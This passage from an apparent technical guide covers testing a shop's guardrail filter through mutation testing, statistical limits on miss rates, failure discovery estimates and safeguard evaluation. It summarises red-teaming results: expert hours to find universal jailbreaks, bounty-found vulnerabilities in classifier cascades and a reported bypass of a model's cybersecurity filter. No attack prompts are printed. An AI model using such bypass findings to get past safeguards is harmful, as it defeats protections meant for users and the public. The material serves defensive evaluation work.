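| Reading cost at 20 seconds each and €30 an hour | €67 | €67 |
| Cost per fault | €1.11 | About €17 |
| Can find faults that both filters share | No | Yes |
| Gives an estimate of the fault rate | No, only a minimum of 0.6% | Yes, about 1% (95% interval 0.4% to 2.5%) |

Reading the disagreements finds 15 times as many faults for the same money. But the shop can't treat 60 faults in 400 messages as its fault rate, because it picked those messages because they looked suspicious. It also can't treat 60 in 10,000 as the full rate, because that assumes every agreement is correct.

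A second sample, drawn from the agreements, can estimate how many faults the comparison missed. If people also read a random 400 of the 9,600 agreements and find two faults, each one represents 24 messages, which suggests about 48 faults among the agreements. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 173, but the first 60 faults are probably not all of them.

A single labelling mistake can change the result considerably because each fault in that sample counts for so much. For an audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two people each labelled the same 1,200 model replies and initially disagreed on 227. The shop should likewise have two people read at least the apparent faults.

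Besides looking for disagreements, the shop could find promising messages by reading the passed messages with the highest scores, since its own filter came closest to blocking these. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. This method would miss a forbidden message that the filter scored close to zero, which a second filter might still flag. *CorrectGuard* (2026) instead trains a separate model to predict which of a filter's verdicts are wrong. It needs labelled examples of right and wrong verdicts for each filter, so the shop could try it once people have read the first few hundred disagreements.

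## Mutation testing: would the tests notice a broken filter?

The shop now has handwritten probes, metamorphic relations and messages saved from its fuzzing campaign. If someone accidentally deletes one of the filter's rules, at least one of these tests should fail. Mutation testing lets the shop check this in advance by running the tests on mutants, which are deliberately faulty copies of the filter.

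### One small fault at a time

The method comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). Each mutant is a copy of the original program with one small fault. The tester takes every test that passes on the original and runs it on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected that mutant.

Here is a simplified version of the shop's filter.

```python
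def blocks(message, account):
    text = normalise(message)
    for number in order_numbers(text):
        if owner(number) != account:
            return True
    return classifier(text[:LIMIT]) >= 0.8
```

Suppose a mutant lacks lines 3 to 5, the rule that blocks any mention of someone else's order. The shop has two tests for this rule (the scores are illustrative).

| Message about a stranger's order | Original filter | Mutant without the rule | Does the test fail? |
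|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the address on order 5512" | Blocks, because of the rule | Blocks, because the classifier scores it 0.95 | No |
| "Has 5512 left the warehouse?" | Blocks, because of the rule | Passes, because the classifier scores it 0.20 | Yes |

Both messages run the rule, so a coverage tool would score the two tests equally. But only the second test can detect the deletion, because the classifier catches the blunt message even without the rule. Any filter with several stages has this problem, since a working stage can hide a fault in another.

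Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can detect them. For example, if the pattern rules ignore capitals and the classifier converts text to lower case itself, removing the normaliser's own lower-case step changes nothing. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the score:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

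No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to judge some of them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20% of mutants are equivalent.

Real faults are often more complicated than one missing rule, but DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward argue that tests able to expose simple errors often expose much more complex ones too. They call this the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues also assume that when competent programmers write an incorrect program, it is still close to correct. Both assumptions seem reasonable for the shop's rules but are harder to defend for its classifier, because nobody wrote the classifier's parameters by hand.

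### Mutation testing at Google, Facebook and Meta

Google has about two billion lines of code, too many to calculate a mutation score for them all. Its system therefore plants faults only in lines that a programmer has just changed and that some test already runs. It then shows the programmer and the reviewers a few of the mutants that the tests missed. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports on almost 17 million mutants from more than 760,000 code changes. Existing tests detected 87.5% of the mutants.

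At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive, meaning that the mutant was equivalent or that a test for it would not be worth having. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A programmer could write a test that checks for 64, but it would fail whenever someone changed the capacity for a good reason.

Most of the improvement came from no longer planting faults in logging code, time settings such as deadlines, and configuration flags. This seems to have raised the share of productive mutants from about 15% to 80%, and further rules raised it to 89%. The median number of mutants per code change also fell, from 820 when every possible fault was planted to 77 when only one was allowed per line, and to 7 when unproductive code was skipped as well. The productivity figures are based on developers' clicks on a feedback button, which cover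 only about 67,000 of the 2.1 million mutants shown, so the other mutants may have been more or less useful.

In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), the same team checked whether mutants are related to real bugs. They collected 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google had already fixed and planted faults in the lines each fix affected. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), the tests accompanying the fix detected at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed. A programmer who had seen that mutant earlier might have written the missing test and found the bug, though nobody can know how many would have.

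The team also examined 50 of the remaining 459 bugs by hand. Better or additional kinds of planted fault might have helped with 27. The other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in a specification, had no obvious matching mutant. Mutation testing can show whether tests check that a program follows its design, but not whether the design is right. For example, if the shop's policy doesn't cover people who receive gifts, no mutant of the filter will reveal the gap.

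Seeing mutants also seems to change how developers write tests. The more often Google's system had shown mutants in a file, the more test code developers tended to add when they changed that file (a rank correlation of 0.9). In projects where developers saw only coverage reports, the correlation was −0.24. Google did not assign projects to the two groups at random, but the team checked several other explanations, such as larger code changes, and found they did not explain the difference.

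Facebook tried to make its mutants more realistic by reversing fixes for real bugs (Beller, Wong and colleagues, 2020, *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*). For example, a fix that added a missing check became a mutant that removed one. Facebook's tests failed to detect 60 to 70% of the more than 15,000 mutants generated, compared with 12.5% at Google. More realistic faults may well be harder to detect, but the gap could also come from differences between the two companies' tests.

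Beller and colleagues showed undetected mutants to 26 developers. Of these, 22 agreed that the mutant revealed a gap in the tests, but only about half would add a test (the paper reports both 11 and 12). One developer who would not add a test explained that the code would soon be retired, which the tool could not have detected.

Meta later had a language model write the faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives the model a past privacy bug and asks for similar faults in other code. The model then writes a test for each fault that the existing tests miss. From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, and 571 new tests. 277 of the new tests ran no additional lines of code, so a team that cared only about coverage would have discarded them.

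Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, but considered only 36% relevant to privacy. The system produced no test for most of the faults. By the paper's estimate, the new tests detected about 15% of the non-equivalent mutants.

Many of the model's mutants were useless. In a sample of 381, people judged 137 to be equivalent, and in 93 cases the model had only added a comment, sometimes describing a bug that wasn't there. Foster and colleagues also used the model to find equivalent mutants, but it caught only 47% of them. The figure rose to 96% when they also discarded mutants that were identical to the original after the added comments were removed.

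A language model can find more gaps in the tests if it can see them. Kiele and colleagues gave models short programming problems and asked for a fault that the tests would miss, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether each fault was real. On one benchmark, 87.7% of the mutants were real faults that the visible tests missed. The figure was 12.2% when the model couldn't see the tests, and 4.4% for a conventional tool that changes code by fixed rules. The shop could use this method to look for missing tests, but it should not calculate a mutation score from the results, because the model has picked faults that the tests are likely to miss.

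### Fuzzers that run a fault without detecting it

Mutants can also measure how good a fuzzer is. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) planted 141,278 faults in seven test programs, all from projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, and ran four fuzzers on them. Each fuzzer had to produce an input that crashed the mutant but not the original program.

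AFL++ did best but detected only 8.8% of the mutants. It ran the faulty code in 30.9% of them, and detected only 28.3% of the faults it reached. Using several fuzzers together helped little, because AFL++ alone found 94.9% of the mutants that any of the four fuzzers detected.

Görz and colleagues examined 100 undetected mutants by hand to find out why the fuzzers missed so many. Eleven were equivalent, and five might have crashed on the right input. The other 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to crash it. A better oracle could therefore help with most of these faults, and better search with only a few. Adding AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors even when the program keeps running, raised AFL++'s detection rate for the faults it reached only from 28.3% to 34.2%, because most wrong behaviour isn't a memory error.

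The planted faults resemble real ones to some extent. For 71 of 100 recent security flaws, one of the team's mutants would have put the flaw back into the repaired program, though sometimes while breaking something else too.

A filter that has lost a rule doesn't crash either, so a fuzzing campaign can detect the loss only if something checks the verdicts.

### Mutants of a guardrail filter

Very little published work applies this method to guardrail filters. In research on language model safety, "mutation" usually means changing the prompt. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, for example, uses the word for 1,836 altered prompts sent to unaltered models.

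One open-source package, Laravel AI Guardrails, does plant faults in guardrail code. According to its *Observability & mutation testing*, a new version of the package fails its automatic checks if its mutation score is below 80%. The requirement covers code with fixed behaviour, such as normalisation and screening rules. It excludes code that handles web requests and database storage, because faults there mostly change the wording of responses or details of database queries. Google similarly excludes logging code from its mutation testing.

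The table below shows how the shop, or any company with a similar filter, could extend the idea to the other parts.

| Mutant | How the fault could really happen | A test that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule for old order numbers | Someone tidies up the rules | A neutrally worded question with a stranger's old order number |
| Skip normalisation | An update changes the order of the steps | A forbidden request with look-alike letters |
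| Raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 | A typing error in the settings | Several forbidden requests that score between 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Cut the input at half the usual length | A new library has a different default | A forbidden request after a long complaint |
| Pass all Polish messages unchecked | A language code is missing from a list | A forbidden request in Polish |
| Remove the clause about gifts from a judge model's prompt | Someone shortens the prompt to save money | A customer asking about a gift she ordered |
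| Retrain without examples about payment details | A data file fails to load | Many requests for other people's payment details |

In the gift test, the filter should allow the message. A suite with only forbidden messages would never detect the missing clause, because removing the clause only makes the filter block messages it should allow.

An undetected prompt mutant can also point to a problem with the judge rather than the tests, since the judge may never have been using the deleted clause. DynaGuard-8B, for example, usually gave the same verdict after testers deleted the rule that a message had broken.

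Past repairs are another source of mutants, as they were at Facebook. If the shop fixes the rule for old order numbers after its fuzzing campaign, it can keep the broken version as a mutant. This mutant is realistic because it reproduces a mistake the shop actually made.

A planted fault can also go wrong. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares faults written by a language model with rule-based ones in the cloud software OpenStack, recommends checking that the changed program runs, that the change stays within the intended part, that the tests reach it, and that it has some observable effect. If the shop's tool deletes a bracket along with a rule and the filter can't start, every test will fail, and the shop won't learn whether its tests check the rule. Laravel AI Guardrails counts mutants that cause errors or time out as detected, so mutants like this one can raise its score.

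Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) lists three obstacles to mutation testing: running time, which is the biggest, sorting the results, and writing tests that reflect requirements rather than what the code happens to do. Running time should be only a small problem for the shop. If the filter takes 20 milliseconds per message, testing 34 mutants on 1,100 messages takes about 12 minutes (illustrative figures), though retraining a classifier takes much longer.

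### Detecting a fault in a trained classifier

A single failed test is enough to detect a deleted rule, because nothing else in the filter has changed. But training a classifier involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two classifiers trained on the same data will disagree on some messages even if neither has a fault. When the mutant is a retrained classifier, the shop has to show that it differs from the original by more than chance would explain.

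*Deep4ge* (2026) gives a criterion that goes back to an earlier tool called DeepCrime. The tester trains the original 15 times and the mutant 15 times, then measures the accuracy of each copy on the test suite. The suite detects the mutant if

*p* < 0.05 and *d* ≥ 0.5.

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread among copies. The condition on *d* excludes differences that are real but small relative to that spread, but it doesn't measure harm. If the spread is only 0.1 percentage points, a drop of 0.05 points satisfies the condition, so the shop should also decide how large a drop matters.

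*Deep4ge* treats any mutant that fails this test as probably equivalent and discards it. That makes sense because its purpose is to build a collection of faulty networks. The same approach wouldn't work for a team measuring its own tests, because removing every undetected mutant from the calculation would always give a score of 100%.

Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, apply a similar method to transformers, the networks behind language models and many text classifiers. They first check that the planted change is in the model. Then they compare a clean copy and a faulty copy trained from the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. They repeat this with five seeds because a fault can look harmful with some seeds but not others. Their models have at most 125 million parameters,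 about the size of the classifiers that many filters use.

Jahan and colleagues base the decision on accuracy and a "sign-flip", presumably the standard statistical test of that name. If a fault had no effect, the faulty copy would be equally likely to do better or worse than its clean partner. The probability that it would do worse in all five pairs by chance is 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%. If the tester also wants to detect improvements, the probability doubles to 6.3%, so five seeds cannot give a result below 5%.

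Some faults in these models are hard to spot without such a comparison. Jahan and colleagues describe a real case in which a popular software library left old parts in a model after replacing them, and further training adjusted only the old parts. Training finished without an error but had no effect on the model's output. With this fault, the shop could retrain its classifier on hundreds of missed messages and end up with a filter that behaves exactly as before.

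Repeated training can still give an unreliable answer. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that two people could follow DeepCrime's procedure on the same fault and reach opposite conclusions, because each had trained a different set of copies. One solution is to report a probability for each test message. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, and their colleagues use

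*KP*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*ᵢ(*t*),

where *k*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if the original copy *i* classifies message *t* correctly and the faulty copy *i* does not, and 0 otherwise. A message with a *KP* of 0.9 detects the fault in nine of ten pairs of copies, so it is more useful than one with a *KP* of 0.2.

The drawback is the time it takes. Ahmed and Makedonski cite a case where creating and testing mutants of one very small image classifier took over 123 hours. *DeepMetis* (2021) notes that DeepCrime trains the original and each mutant 20 times by default. *MuFF* (2025) avoids the repeated training by altering a network after it has been trained, but Ahmed and Makedonski cite evidence that such faults are generally less realistic. One of DeepCrime's standard faults deletes part of the training data, which is close to removing a category. Removing each of the shop's six policy categories in turn, with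 five seeds, would require 30 faulty copies and five clean ones, which is manageable for a small classifier.

### How many messages a comparison needs

Even with the training fixed, the result depends on which messages are in the test suite. Suppose the original filter blocks 92% of forbidden messages and a mutant blocks 88% (all figures in this example are illustrative). If the shop tests each on a separate set of *n* messages, the standard comparison is

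*z* = (0.92 − 0.88) / √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / *n*),

where 0.90 is the average of the two rates. A *z* above 1.96 corresponds to a *p* below 0.05.

| Messages per filter | Original blocks | Mutant blocks | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 460 | 440 | 2.11 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 184 | 176 | 1.33 | 0.18 |

The same four-point drop is significant with 500 messages per filter but not with 200. Even with 500 messages, if the true rates are 92% and 88%, about 44% of such tests would fail to find a significant difference, because the measured rates vary from one set of messages to the next.

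The shop can do better by giving both filters the same messages. With separate sets, one filter may do worse because its messages were harder. With a shared set, the shop can count only the messages on which the filters disagree. Suppose both filters receive the same 200 messages, and the original alone blocks 9 of them while the mutant alone blocks 1. The totals are still 184 and 176. But if the fault had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the difference is now significant. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

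The comparison shows that these two trained copies differ, but not that the missing training data caused the difference. The shop still has to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

It also helps to test the category of messages that the fault should affect. A drop in the overall block rate from 92% to 88% could mean that the mutant is slightly worse at everything, or that it blocks only 52% of requests for payment details, if those make up a tenth of the forbidden messages and the other rates are unchanged. In the second case, 25 messages about payment details would be plenty to detect the fault, because the original would block about 23 of them and the mutant about 13. The shop would need hundreds of messages to detect it from the average over all categories.

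### Scoring the shop's tests

Suppose the shop makes 40 mutants of its filter and finds that four are equivalent. It runs its handwritten probes on all the mutants, then adds tests based on metamorphic relations, such as translating a message or putting a long complaint in front of it.

| Planted fault | Mutants | Equivalent | Detected by probes | Detected with relations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
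| Rule deleted | 12 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Normalisation step skipped | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold shifted | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Input cut earlier | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Language dropped | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Retrained without one category | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 4 | 22 | 32 |

The probes detect 22 of the 36 non-equivalent mutants, a score of 61%. Adding the relations raises this to 32, or 89%. Most of the gain comes from languages and long messages.

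Laravel AI Guardrails divides by all mutants, including equivalent ones. By that formula the shop's final score would be 32/40, which is exactly the 80% that the package requires. To compare two scores, a reader therefore needs to know how each team treated equivalent mutants and which faults it planted. The shop could raise its own score to 91% without improving any tests, by adding eight more faults that its tests easily detect.

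The four undetected mutants are more useful to the shop than the score. Two of them are missing a rule, but the classifier still catches the messages that rule would have caught when the wording is blunt. The shop should write neutrally worded test messages that only those rules can catch, like the question about whether order 5512 has left the warehouse.

The other two mutants shift the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 or 0.81. The shop would need test messages that score almost exactly 0.80 to detect them, and tests using those messages would probably fail every time it retrained the classifier, even if the new version were better. Such tests would be like Google's test for a list capacity of 64, so the shop can reasonably leave both mutants undetected.

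## How much testing is enough

A high mutation score means that the shop's tests would probably detect a broken rule. It doesn't show how often the intact filter misses a forbidden request, or when the shop can stop looking for misses. Testers often answer these questions by judgement, which statistics can partly replace. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

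### What a clean result proves

If a filter misses a share *p* of forbidden messages, the chance that it blocks *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 messages, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be even smaller with a higher miss rate. So if the shop finds no misses in 300 independent tests, it can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, when there are no misses in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

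A few misses don't rule out a low limit, but establishing one takes more tests. The table shows roughly how many tests the shop needs.

| Misses found | For a limit of 5% | For a limit of 1% | For a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,290 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,750 |

The highest acceptable miss rate depends on the shop's traffic and on how much harm a leak would do. For example, if customers send 200 forbidden requests a month, a filter with a 1% miss rate lets about two of them through, though the model may still refuse to answer.

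The miss rate in one language can also be well above the overall limit. If the shop divides 300 tests among its eight languages, each gets about 37, and a clean result only limits each language's miss rate to about 8%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean tests per language, or 472 in all. But with eight separate limits, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 99 clean tests per language, or 792 in all, that chance falls below 5%.

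The shop can't do this for every cell in its coverage table, because running 59 tests on each of the 96 forbidden combinations of policy category, phrasing and language would take 5,664 tests. It has to pick the cells where a miss is most likely or would do the most harm.

### Forty variants of one message

All these figures assume independent tests. If the filter blocks a request for a stranger's address, it will probably also block the same request with a typing error, so the second test adds little. When each seed has *m* variants, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent tests is

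*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same seed. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for unrelated messages, and 1 if the filter always gets all the variants of a seed right or all of them wrong. With 50 seeds, 40 variants of each and a correlation of 0.3, the shop's 2,000 tests are equivalent to 2,000/12.7, or about 157, independent tests. The next table shows other ways to divide the 2,000 messages.

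| Seeds | Variants of each | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 541 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 4 | 1,053 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Writing more variants of the same 50 seeds would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would count as only 50/0.3, or about 167, independent tests. The shop's 1,100 stored messages have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they include five wordings of each combination. At the same correlation, the 550 forbidden ones count as about 250 independent tests.

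The shop can estimate ρ only from a run with some failures. Its fuzzing campaign suggests strong clustering, since 290 misses about collecting parcels came from only 31 seeds. After a run with no failures, it would have to use a value from earlier testing. A more cautious method counts each seed as one test and doesn't need ρ. If the filter blocks every variant of all 50 seeds, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of similar seeds would produce any misses among 40 variants.

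### Stopping before the planned end

The shop should choose the number of tests in advance and report all of them. A filter with a miss rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. But if the shop keeps running new batches of 300 and reports the first one without a miss, the chance of getting such a batch within ten tries is about 40%.

Some methods let testers stop early without misleading themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes the institute's free program, optstop. As results arrive, optstop recalculates the range in which the true score probably lies, and it stops testing when that range is narrow enough or no longer changing. In trials on public benchmarks, this cut the planned runs by 57 to 97% without affecting the scores. Arviv's *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports an 80% saving on a leaderboard of models that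 read images and text, for a tester who accepts a range 2.5 percentage points wide.

That width is fine for a model that scores around 70%, but the shop couldn't use it to tell a miss rate of 0.2% from one of 2%. A run can also look settled only because a rare event hasn't happened yet, so the institute made optstop collect more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. The shop would need the same precaution for misses.

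### Estimating what nobody has found yet

A miss rate counts all misses alike, but the shop also wants to know whether there are kinds of failure it hasn't found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes a method for this from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest never catches every species. The number of species caught only once is a good guide to how many are missing, because if nearly every species has turned up many times, there are probably few left to find. *STADS* treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

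If *f*₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once among *n* inputs, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is approximately

*U* = *f*₁ / *n*.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. For the shop, a species is a group of failures with a shared cause. If 12 groups each appear exactly once in 2,000 inputs (illustrative counts), the chance that the next input reveals a new group is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The shop should expect to run about 167 more inputs to find one. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few groups, and its 95% interval is about 0.2% to 1%.

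A related formula estimates how many species remain, using *f*₂, the number that appeared exactly twice:

*f*₀ = *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If four groups appeared twice, about 144/8 = 18 groups are still missing. Each is rare, turning up on average once in about 3,000 inputs. The shop can then predict what another *m* inputs would achieve:

*U*(*n* + *m*) = (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n**f*₀ / (*n**f*₀ + *f*₁))ᵐ⁺¹.

Another 2,000 inputs should lower the chance of finding a new group from 0.6% to about 0.3%. This would double the original sample, and ecologists normally advise against predicting beyond that.

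Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, by running the fuzzer AFL on it for a week. Each path through the code counted as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
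| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

After 24 hours, new paths had become about nine times rarer, but someone who watched only the time since the last new path would have thought the fuzzer was progressing faster.

The estimated share of paths was less reliable. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths, and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the earlier total was probably too high and the later one was certainly too low. The shop should trust the estimated chance of finding a new group more than the estimated number of groups left.

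### When the estimate stops applying

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the generator keeps producing each kind of input with roughly the same probability. A guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it builds on its earlier discoveries. Ten minutes into Böhme's campaign, a similar formula predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the code's statements by minute 15, but it had run 83.3%. Böhme argues that this bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, and most of the later predictions were within one percentage point of the actual coverage.

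The shop's fuzzing tool also shifts its effort towards whichever changes have worked. To get a usable estimate, the shop should do a separate run with fixed settings and only one variant per seed. With 40 variants per seed, a new failure group would tend to appear many times or not at all. Few groups would appear exactly once, so the estimate would drop towards zero even if many groups remained undiscovered.

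Changing the generator invalidates the estimate. If the shop adds requests spread over several messages, for example, it has to start the count again, because its 2,000 single messages don't show how the filter fails on conversations. The estimate also leaves out failures that the oracle doesn't recognise. If the shop finds no failures, *f*₁ is 0 and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. In that case, it is better to report the 3/*n* limit.

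### A low miss rate and a determined attacker

A miss rate depends on where the messages come from, so the shop should name the source whenever it reports the rate. The filter may miss a different share of forbidden requests in last year's customer messages than in a covering array, where one test in eight might be in Polish even if hardly any customers write in Polish.

An attacker chooses the messages and can keep trying. If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

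| Tries | Miss rate of 1% | Miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

Even after 300 clean tests show that a filter's miss rate is below 1%, the rate may still be high enough that an attacker could probably get past the filter in 300 tries. Limiting tries helps. If the team locks an account after five blocked messages, an attacker needs about 60 accounts to make 300 tries.

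But real tries aren't independent. Someone who keeps rewording an idea that has already failed will do worse than the formula predicts, and an attacker who learns from each block may do much better. A fixed test suite can't measure these effects, because the tester chose all the inputs before seeing how the filter responded to any of them. The AI Security Institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its staff, who posed as attackers and could adapt, got past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

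The choice of attacks matters even among skilled testers. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study on how attack selection can make an evaluation of AI monitors misleading.

### What official guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), apparently still the current version in late 2026, sets out five steps for developers of advanced models:

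1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might try to get past them, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as expert attacks, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders produce or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

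For the shop, the first step might produce this requirement: "A logged-in customer must not be able to obtain another customer's order data, assuming she has no access to staff accounts." Under this wording, an employee's misuse of a staff account would not count as a failure, so the shop would need another safeguard against it.

The five steps don't set a pass mark. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) outlines one way to do so. In its hypothetical example, a developer has experts attack the safeguards and measures how much effort they need to succeed. A model then uses that measurement to estimate how many real attackers would give up and how much harm would remain. If the estimated harm is below a level chosen in advance, the developer can release the system. After release, continued testing or a bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses,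 shows whether attacks are becoming easier.

Unlike a miss rate alone, this connects test results to harm. But the answer also depends on inputs that are hard to check, such as how many people will try and how long they will persist. The institute presents it as one possible approach and expects developers to adapt it.

### Expert hours

Resistance to adaptive attackers is usually measured by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards on most forbidden requests in a given field. The Trends Report compares two models released six months apart on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes with the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours and a new method with the later one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May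 2026 the institute's testers had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

One figure can't describe a whole system. On one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to get past the safeguards for biological requests but only ten minutes in another field. As with benchmark scores, a good result on weapons requests is weak evidence that a system protects order data.

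Cunningham and colleagues publish unusually detailed results for four generations of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if a single method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Methods that worked on all eight |
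|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Cascade with an activation classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system, and the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These are strong results, but the ranking of the systems is less certain than they suggest. If the newest and oldest systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the newest. The protected models also differed, and the questions and rewards changed between some rounds.

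Applying the 3/*n* rule to hours suggests that similar testers would find at most one method for all eight questions in about 580 hours. This estimate depends heavily on the testers being similar, because a bounty that finds no such method is evidence about its participants and the tools they had. Bounty participants found no such method for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

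### Reports after release

The most recent large test of such safeguards began when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave attackers nothing new because weaker models could produce everything the researchers had obtained. The company trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

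The 99% rate is for one known technique, so it can't show how well the filter will work against new ones. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of tests behind it. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and opened a programme for outside researchers to report cybersecurity bypasses.

Anthropic expects more bypasses, so it has also drafted a scale for rating them, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. The shop could similarly rate a trick that reveals any customer's address as more serious than one that reveals one delivery date.

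Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have both supported bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that safeguards work unless people are looking for bypasses and have somewhere to report them. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave also complains that companies dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to act on it.

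### An acceptance checklist

The shop can combine these measures into a checklist, as long as it sets every limit before testing starts. The limits and results below are illustrative.

| Measure | Condition for release | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in each language | 95% confidence that no language exceeds 5% | None in 99 messages in seven languages, 4 in 99 in Polish (limit about 12%) | No |
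| False blocks on ordinary messages | Upper limit of 1% | 11 in 2,000 (limit 0.9%) | Yes |
| False blocks on messages that resemble forbidden ones | Upper limit of 10% | 18 in 300 (limit about 9%) | Yes |
| Mutation score | At least 85%, leaving out equivalent mutants | 32 of 36 (89%) | Yes |
| Chance that the next input shows a new failure group | At most 0.5%, with the generator's settings fixed | 12 in 2,000 (0.6%) | No |
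| Expert effort | 40 hours without finding a method that works on most of 20 test orders | 40 hours, one method that works on a single order | Yes |

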